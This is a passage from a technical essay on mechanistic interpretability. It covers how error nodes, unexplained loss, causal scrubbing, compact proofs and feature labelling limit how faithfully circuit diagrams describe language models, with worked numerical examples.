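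Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the researchers ran the replacement model without adding the errors back, each layer received slightly wrong input from earlier layers, and the transcoder had trained only on correct input. The small model's replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers had selected ones that the original completes correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

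### Nodes that come from nowhere

The researchers add an error node at every layer and token position. Later features respond to the whole residual stream, including the part that came from errors, so error nodes have outgoing edges. The researchers calculate the strengths of these edges in much the same way as for edges from features.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". The errors depend on the tokens and on what the earlier layers did with them, but drawing that dependence as edges would require a formula for how $y - \hat{y}$ changes with each earlier feature. That formula would have to include the original MLP, which the transcoder replaces. The method instead records the error on one prompt and inserts it as a constant.

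Anyone tracing an answer backward has to stop at an error node. Usually enough other paths remain to find something interesting, but almost none did when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled harmful request. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active afterward, but the researchers could not trace where they came from.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find this very surprising, because the prompt was unlike typical text and a transcoder will probably imitate a model poorly on such prompts. That seems right, and it means the average error is a poor estimate of the error on unusual prompts, which may well be the ones people most want explained.

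### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Der and colleagues define completeness as the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens rather than errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from tokens to the output that run entirely through features.

Take a graph with one feature. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.6 of its input from tokens and 0.4 from another error node. Only the path from the tokens through the feature to the output avoids the errors, so

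$$\text{replacement} = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, because that is its influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the 0.7 that the output receives from the feature as explained, even though part of that feature's own input is not. The replacement score counts any path that starts at an error node as unexplained.

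Ameisen and colleagues present a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone". The graph scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. By the replacement score, 39 percent of the influence starts at error nodes. The calculation uses absolute values, and some of the influences may cancel, so the features do not necessarily produce 61 percent of the logit.

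The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. If every node on a path gets 90 percent of its input from features or tokens, a two-step path keeps 81 percent and a five-step path keeps 59 percent. On the same prompt, ordinary transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer, score 0.78 on completeness, almost the same as the cross-layer version, but only 0.37 on replacement. Path length probably helps explain the low replacement score, since cross-layer features can skip layers and therefore have shorter paths.

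A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better scores either. Der and colleagues compared ways of training features to describe whole turns in a conversation. One set had a larger error than another on individual tokens (16.7 percent against 16.2 percent), but its graphs had higher completeness and replacement scores. The scores also rose with conversation length, for reasons the researchers have not yet investigated.

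Some teams keep the model's own neurons as nodes, which avoids imitation error because the neurons already add up to the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues tried setting weakly active neurons to zero, because strongly active ones are easier to interpret. Transcoders did much better than the remaining neurons on reconstruction and interpretability considered together.

### An exact match guaranteed by subtraction

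Adding the errors back makes the local replacement model match the original's output no matter how bad the transcoder is. If the features contributed nothing, the error would equal the whole MLP output, and adding it back would still give a perfect match. The match therefore shows that the researchers computed the errors correctly, but it is not evidence that the features work like the parts they replace.

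Suppose part of a network triples its input, while its imitation adds 3. When the input is 2, the real part outputs 6 and the imitation outputs 5, so the researcher records an error of 1 and adds it to the imitation's output to get 6. This correction works only when the input is 2. If the input rises to 4, the real part outputs 12, but the corrected imitation outputs $4 + 3 + 1 = 8$.

Even an error of zero would not show that a transcoder computes the same function as the part of the model it imitates. If one multiplies its input by 3 and the other adds 3, both output 4.5 for an input of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce every output in its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function.

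They also describe a likely example of this difference, in which the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders replace this chain with first-layer features that write directly to many later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but inaccurate if the model does strengthen the Copenhagen signal step by step. Shortcuts that raise the replacement score can thus make the described mechanism less accurate, and no error node marks where this happens.

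### Testing by disturbance

Matching outputs can't show that the mechanisms match, so Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models and compared the results. In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the later features changed in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly by size.

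This is a good result, though some of the agreement may come from the method itself. With attention frozen, a direct edge represents a fixed multiplication, and the original model performs nearly the same multiplication during the test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are therefore almost certain to pass. The test is more informative about whether the disturbance then affects later features as the graph predicts.

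To compare the local replacement model with the original as a whole, the researchers made the same small change to both at a single token position and measured how activity changed in later layers. They froze attention in both models and held the errors constant in the replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between them. The normalized squared difference was about 40 percent.

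Over the following layers, the changes in the two models gradually diverged in direction and came to differ greatly in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors are the cause, because they prevent the replacement model from rescaling a vector that has grown too long, which the original model can do. Larger transcoders, which had lower reconstruction errors, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. So shrinking the error nodes doesn't necessarily bring the replacement's mechanism closer to the original's.

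Part of a signal may also travel through the errors. Setting a feature to zero removes only what the transcoder captured of the signal and leaves any part in the error unchanged. This would help to explain why Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output. They suspect that their interventions do not fully capture the mechanisms.

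Their diagrams therefore seem most reliable for showing which groups of features increase or decrease the activity of others over a few layers. The tests support them much less for predicting the size of an effect at the other end of the network.

### What the error contains

Researchers call the unexplained activity "dark matter". Much of what they know about it comes from studying sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder uses a few active features to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

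*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines how much of the error a linear formula can predict from the original activity. Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned a feature for the first number but not the second. It reconstructs (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 4). A linear formula that sets the first number to zero and keeps the second will predict the error for any such activity. Linearly predictable error may therefore consist of features that a bigger autoencoder would learn.

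Other errors don't follow any linear formula. If a feature switches on only above a threshold of 1, an input of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.8, while an input of 3 leaves none. The first error is 1 times the input and the second is 0 times the input, so no single multiplier predicts both.

In Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector linearly, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent. They could predict more than 90 percent of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, if the number of active features stayed the same, the nonlinear part of the error hardly shrank as the autoencoders grew. This suggests that adding features of the same kind would eventually stop helping.

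The nonlinear part of the error is also slightly harder to turn into features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the autoencoders failed to explain about 59 percent of the nonlinear part and 54 percent of the linear part. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither looks like harmless noise.

In one experiment relevant to the missing edges into error nodes, they tried to predict the error at one layer from features in earlier parts of the network, and could account for up to about 10 percent of it. Edges based on these predictions might be useful in a circuit diagram, but they would leave most of the error without an interpretable cause.

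Training an autoencoder on a narrower subject seems to remove more of the linear part of its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma model. The specialized autoencoders left smaller errors, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The general-purpose ones left more linear structure that they could in principle have learned. Some of their error may therefore come from ordinary features that were left out because an autoencoder can learn only a limited number.

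More recent work makes the total harder to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, which combine structure that doesn't suit a sparse set of features with structure that does but was fitted poorly. One example is a model that tracks a character count along a curve in its activity. Approximating the curve more closely with straight pieces takes more pieces. But the survey points out that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must remain however many features are added. Researchers who included such a permanent error in their fit left its cause unresolved.

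The reported percentage can also be misleadingly low. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that autoencoders reconstruct one dominant direction in a model's activity almost perfectly. If this direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variation, then

$$\text{error in the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

With $w = 0.8$ and a reported error of 10 percent, the error outside the dominant direction is about 50 percent. Letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder cut the remaining error by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models tested. These results are for autoencoders, so we can't use them to work out how much to correct the 11.5 and 21.7 percent for transcoders, but they are a good reason to check what total an error percentage is measured against.

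### Splitting up the weights instead

Another approach leaves its remainder in the weights rather than in the activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a language model's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. For each matrix,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent responds to activity along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

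The two kinds of remainder behave differently when the input changes. If a researcher splits a single weight of 1.00 into 0.60, 0.38 and a remainder of 0.02, the remainder adds 0.1 to the output for an input of 5 and 0.2 for an input of 10. An error node recorded at an input of 5 would add 0.1 in both cases. $\Delta$ is as unreadable as an error node, but it is part of the network's weights, so its contribution still depends on the activity before it.

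Bushnaq and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the network should never need their remainder, $\Delta$. They set its importance to zero by definition and train it to be small. To test the claim, they removed $\Delta$ from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters while keeping every subcomponent, and the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72.

Most of what their descriptions miss consists of subcomponents that have been found but left out for the prompt in question. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use across the model, but on average only about 205 count as important at a given token position, as estimated by a second network trained for the purpose. Keeping only those raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff.

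Bushnaq and colleagues want to be able to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination, because two of them could cancel each other and look harmless only when both are gone. They used a search algorithm to find the most damaging combinations. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2, a very large difference. They would like the decomposition to be more robust, but don't think it should withstand every attack, because a long search can exploit tiny effects in parts that hardly matter in practice.

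A small graph can miss much of a model's computation. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". A graph of 14 subcomponents also predicts it when everything else is fully removed, but fails completely when the search algorithm chooses what to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues call this graph "a very incomplete account of the computation". The graph they made using the stricter test, with the search algorithm, had 162 subcomponents, even though the prompt was shorter and ended at "u".

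They call even their fuller explanations incomplete because an attribution graph, including Anthropic's, records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. It is like knowing the strength of each of the three arrows in the feed-forward loop but nothing about the gate.

The strengths can also be wrong, because Bushnaq and colleagues estimate them from the effects of tiny changes. If an attention head gives almost all its attention to one token, a tiny change upstream makes almost no difference, while removing the upstream part entirely might shift the head's attention to another token. The estimated strength would then be close to zero even though the part matters a lot. The team hopes to study the functions themselves but has only preliminary results so far.

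### Deleting the error node

An error node marks a gap that researchers know about but can't yet fill, which makes the graph a sketch in the terms used for mechanisms. The node includes the activity that the features do not reproduce, at the correct strength for that prompt, but doesn't show what the activity represents or where it came from. A graph with an error node can be true, provided that readers don't take the absence of incoming edges to mean that the error has no cause.

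Deleting the error node changes this, because the edges into a feature in an attribution graph must add up to its total input. In the one-feature graph above, deleting both error nodes leaves only the path from the tokens through the feature to the output. The graph then implies that the tokens supply all of the feature's input and that the feature supplies all of the output's, when the true shares are 0.6 and 0.7. A figure drawn this way is false, and it is an idealization if the people who drew it knew the true shares.

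Ameisen and colleagues warn that their circuits are only partial descriptions, because of error nodes and because their figures leave out many of the features. A reader who sees only the figure won't know how large those omissions are. A score for the reduced graph could help. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores that count only features that someone has placed in a group and treat the rest as unexplained. If the one-feature figure included a replacement score of 0.42, readers would know that more than half of the influence on the output came from outside the drawn path.

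## Unexplained loss: performance the description does not recover

Researchers can also test a description by running the network with the description in place of the part it describes, and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. The rise in loss is the unexplained loss. Papers often report it as a share, called the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

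Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{substituted}}$ is the loss with the description substituted for the part, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the part ablated and no description in its place. A description scores 1 if it works as well as the part and 0 if it works no better than the ablation.

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, replacing part of the network with its description raises it to 3.2, and ablating that part raises it to 7.0. The description recovers (7.0 − 3.2) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 95 percent. If a milder ablation raises the loss only to 3.5, the same description recovers (3.5 − 3.2) / (3.5 − 3.0), or 60 percent. So 95 percent means very little unless the paper also reports how much the ablation raised the loss.

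The rise of 0.2 is the same in both cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the plain rise, which it calls the splice cost. It finds that the splice cost falls by up to 44 percent when the dominant direction bypasses the autoencoder.

Converting loss to perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$, shows what 0.2 means for prediction. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 3.2 gives about 24.5, which is 22 percent higher. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore falls by 18 percent. These reductions multiply across tokens, so the model gives a typical ten-token phrase about a seventh of the probability it gave before.

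### Loss converted into training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, which sets the residual stream to zero. But zero ablation erases everything the earlier layers computed, which makes the loss so high that even a very poor description scores well.

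"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports a loss-recovered score of 98.2 percent for an autoencoder inserted into GPT-4. The paper's preferred measure is the compute needed to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with that same autoencoder inserted, which was 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures can differ so much because late in training, a small improvement takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with the small language model whose weights they split into subcomponents. For each version of the decomposed model, they found the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss.

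| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the remainder raised the loss by only 0.01, which looks harmless, but it undid the last 18 percent of the training.

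These 2026 figures cover all 24 of the weight matrices the team decomposed, while the GPT-4 figure covers a single layer, so 8 to 27 percent compares well with 10 percent. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both models used their training compute equally well, and one of them has only four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no published figure besides the one for GPT-4, so it's hard to tell how much performance the best current descriptions of large models would lose on this scale.

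The compute figure is better than the fraction of loss recovered because it doesn't depend on the method used to remove the part. But it measures only how much predictive ability is missing, not which abilities. A model with a description inserted may fail at quite different things from a model that stopped training early. If the two fail at similar things, the GPT-4 autoencoder missed much of what separates GPT-4 from a weaker model, which may well be what people most want explained.

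### What an average can hide

An average rise of 0.2 in loss could mean that the description is slightly worse on every token, or that it is perfect on 98 percent of tokens and the loss rises by 10 on the other 2 percent. A rise of 10 divides the probability of the right token by about 22,000, so the description fails completely on those tokens.

Rare failures hardly affect the average loss. If the loss rises by 10 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by 0.001. With a removal loss of 7.0, the description still recovers 99.975 percent of the performance. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a description could miss how a model handles them and still score almost perfectly.

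A high reconstruction score can also conceal substantial loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B score 99.96 percent but miss 33 percent of the variation outside the dominant direction.

### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness test replaces only the activity outside the circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test that also changes activity inside the circuit in every way that should make no difference if the researchers' hypothesis is right.

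Suppose a small network receives three numbers. Researchers think that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two answers with an OR gate. They think the third number and another part, C, don't matter. If they are right, when the input is (5, 6, 7), they can replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. They can take C's activity from any input. They make all the permitted replacements at once, choosing at random and working back from the output, and average the loss over many runs.

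If A actually responds to the size of the first number, replacing 5 with 8 changes its output and may raise the loss, even though A belongs in the circuit. So the test checks what researchers think the parts do, as well as which parts they think matter.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that the model relies on three attention heads, two that check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and a third that checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the researchers specified how the first two heads got their information, the scrubbed model recovered 88 percent of the performance, and when they specified this for the third head instead, it recovered 84 percent. When they specified it for all three,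 it recovered 72 percent, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more activations to be replaced.

The 72 percent also depends on the baseline. Redwood Research set zero percent at the model's loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The intact model has a loss of 0.0003, so it is extremely confident, and its loss is very high whenever the shuffled answer is wrong. If the shuffle made half of the answers wrong, the baseline loss would be roughly 4, and recovering 72 percent would leave a loss of about 1.1. A model that always gave each answer a probability of one half would have a loss of only 0.69. The scrubbed model could still be right most of the time, since a few very confident mistakes can produce a loss of 1.1.

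The test also showed that the popular explanation of induction leaves out much of what the model did. In this explanation, a model sees a token again and predicts whatever followed it last time, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The simple version recovered 35 percent of a two-layer model's performance. A revised version recovered 86 percent by letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding paths for information to reach it, and treating three earlier heads as special cases.

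A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If it leaves out parts that lower the correct answer's score, like GPT-2's negative heads, the scrubbed model can perform better than it should, which hides other omissions. Scrubbing can also improve performance by separating two errors that always occur together. If both are +1 or both are −1, they add up to +2 or −2, but when they are sampled from different inputs, they cancel half the time.

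Few researchers have built on causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability a few months later. He suspects that others avoid the method partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". Another commenter replied that explanations of toy models doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well when tested with it. A member of the original team also said they were confused about how to interpret the scores, which seems reasonable because the scores depend heavily on the baseline.

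### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing samples its inputs, so it can miss rare failures too. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

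Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs establishes this figure, but it requires no understanding of the model and is impractical for a large one. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The explanation here is that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

The explanation ignores several small terms. One is the effect of a number's position on the attention it gets. Zero-ablating this term left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93 percent. Another is the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without going through the head. This path also contributes almost nothing. By the usual standards, a researcher could leave both terms out of the diagram.

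Because a proof can't leave out a term just for being small, Gross and colleagues had to assume that whatever they didn't explain took the values that would harm the model most. Their shorter proofs check fewer cases and rely on more of these assumptions.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Treat the head and the direct path separately | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
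| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the direct path, bounding the rest carefully | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, bounding the rest crudely | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

The last proof guarantees a correct answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The model is the same in every row, and the term that causes the collapse in the guarantee barely affects the model's real accuracy.

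The guarantee collapses because worst cases add up even when the actual errors cancel. Suppose one term is either +10 or −10 and another is always its opposite. Their sum is always 0, but bounding each term separately guarantees only that the sum is at least −20. Gross and colleagues raised the guaranteed accuracy of the full explanation from 34.9 to 70.2 percent by splitting terms into an average and deviations from it.

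More components make the problem worse. Suppose three large components contribute 3.2 to a logit difference and each of 4,000 others contributes at most 0.02 in either direction. If their signs are random, the others would typically total about 1.3 in either direction. But a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where they total −80, so it is useless here. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

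An explanation may therefore be correct even if its guarantee is weak. The guarantee may be weak because nobody has explained why the small terms stay harmless when they combine. A diagram that omits those terms as noise depends on this fact about the network without including it. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, even a good circuit diagram might never yield a strong guarantee.

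A proof has to deal with rare inputs. The head is described as copying what it attends to, but this explanation fails for numbers below about 7. The failure matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on about 0.01 percent of inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would probably contain no such inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a promising way to compare explanations because they account for many of the qualities that philosophers of science value. The strength of the guarantee reflects an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity. This makes it harder to improve one by sacrificing the other unnoticed. So far, the method works only on very small models.

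Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something narrower about image-recognition networks. They join a network to a copy of its circuit and use a program that checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

Here $f_C$ is the circuit, $f_G$ is the full network, and the region contains every image within a small distance of some chosen images. A similar check covers every value that the removed parts could take within such a region. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sampled images could become unfaithful after even tiny changes to the image. The guarantee covers infinitely many untested inputs within the region, but no images outside it.

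### Training networks with less left over

Gao and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of improving the description. They trained weight-sparse transformers by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, including the one about quotation marks.

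At the same loss on these tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predict code equally well. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right token. Adding connections could lower the loss as far as the team wanted.

Researchers used one circuit to predict a failure, then confirmed it in the full model. The model's task is to close a list with one bracket or two. In the circuit description, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting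 what kind of input would make the model fail is better evidence for the circuit than a low average loss.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A weight-sparse model therefore performs only as well as a dense model trained with 0.1 to 1 percent of as much compute, compared with 10 percent for the GPT-4 autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the strongest ones.

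Small circuits with low loss can also misrepresent the model they came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models, as Gao and colleagues had. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, though the model had no reason to have learned it. A similar circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

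In another test, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names, and every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

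Normalization helps pruned circuits reach a low loss. Suppose the full model's final vector has a length of 10 and a component of 5 toward the right answer. A pruned circuit's vector might have a length of 1 and a component of only 0.5 in that direction. Dividing by the length gives 0.5 in both cases, so the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, even though its original component was a tenth as large. When Drori froze the normalization scaling factors at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but freezing the factors didn't reliably make the circuits behave like the model on new prompts.

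Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training. The replacement models behind attribution graphs have a related weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, using a toy network with a known computation, that transcoders can take shortcuts like those suspected in the Copenhagen graph. These shortcuts produce the same output as the original computation, so no measure of unexplained loss would detect them.

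*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. To connect sparse models to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activity into a dense model's activity and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A second attempt, to make the dense model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect.

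## Grouping parts and giving them names

The labels in a diagram's boxes don't affect its faithfulness score or its loss. Both would stay the same if two labels were swapped, so a circuit can score well and still mislead readers about what its parts do. Most labels also cover more than one part. For example, the "say D\_" box in the acronym figure contains six features.

Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a property relevant to the prompt. Depending on the group, the features are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar edges. The researchers generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure how good their groups are and left readers to judge.

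A group can include features that mostly respond to something other than what its label describes. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" box includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for this prompt, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the feature does in general.

### No single "say during" feature

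Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all twelve prompts they had written for Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete with "during". Every feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be more specific in larger transcoders. Yet a diagram for any one of these prompts would probably show a single box labeled "say during".

Suppose features 1 and 2 promote "during" on one prompt, and features 3 and 4 promote it on another. The statement "a group of features promotes 'during' here" is true of both prompts. It leaves out how many features there are and how they differ, so it is the kind of abstraction Boone and Piccinini accept, in which a complex component counts as one unit.

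Using the same label in two diagrams can mislead readers, who will assume that both boxes stand for the same part of the model. Switching off features 1 and 2 would not stop the model from writing "during" on the second prompt, because features 3 and 4 would still be there, but a reader relying on the label may predict that it would. The grouping is accurate for each prompt, but the shared name suggests a general-purpose component that nobody has found. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

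### A feature for 6 + 9

Researchers can check a feature's label thoroughly when the task is arithmetic. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they can plot the feature's activity on every one. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based on text examples.

One feature responds when one of the numbers being added ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed the places where it was active. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but the feature is inactive for 37 + 58, whose sum also ends in 5.

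The mistake matters because the wrong label hides a step. A feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold, so if $f(x, y)$ is the total for final digits $x$ and $y$, and each digit contributes separately, then

$$f(6,9) + f(7,8) = f(6,8) + f(7,9)$$

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that gets its input directly from the two digits therefore can't respond to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 without also responding to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. The model needs an intermediate step to recognize sums ending in 5, and the 6 + 9 feature is part of that step, so the wrong label describes something the feature could not do alone.

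Few subjects allow this kind of check. For example, nobody can list every harmful request and plot a refusal feature's response to each. Ameisen and colleagues expect mistakes in labels for such features to be much worse.

### Three accounts of addition

Three research groups have described how language models add, and their descriptions sound quite different.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favor certain answers. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers picked out the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B. One neuron activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, and neurons with other rules raise it further.

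Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems the rule covers, so a neuron labeled "first number is even" may not activate for many even numbers. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covers from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. The researchers say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't activate on problems they should respond to, and because other rules still support the right answer.

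Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a "clock" instead. They find that models represent a number $a$ partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths. Adding the two gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway around, where the numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle with $T = 100$, the same addition ends at 0.95 of a turn, and the model can then read off 95.

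To test this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the inputs to its most important neurons with values calculated from fitted waves. With the other 99 percent of neurons ablated, the model performed about 75 percent as well with these values as with the real ones. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but their account is a mechanism sketch because it leaves this central step unexplained.

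Ameisen and colleagues traced "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph, one path uses the 6 + 9 feature to find the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Together, the paths produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

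Each account leaves out something that another includes. The bag of heuristics has no connections between its rules, the clock has no individual rules, and the graph covers only one problem, with attention held fixed. The first two are also partly false, because the bag of heuristics describes patchy neurons as if they followed a rule and the clock describes uneven activity as smooth waves.

These descriptions are largely compatible. Take a neuron whose activity follows a wave with $T = 10$ that peaks when the sum ends in 5. One researcher could describe it by the rule "sum ends in 5", and another could say that it reads the clock. The descriptions differ slightly. At sums ending in 6, the wave is still at 81 percent of its peak, while a strict rule would give zero. Ameisen and colleagues find that some important features resemble such waves, but others, like one that promotes numbers starting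 with 95, do not. Weisberg counts keeping several partial accounts of one system as a kind of idealization.

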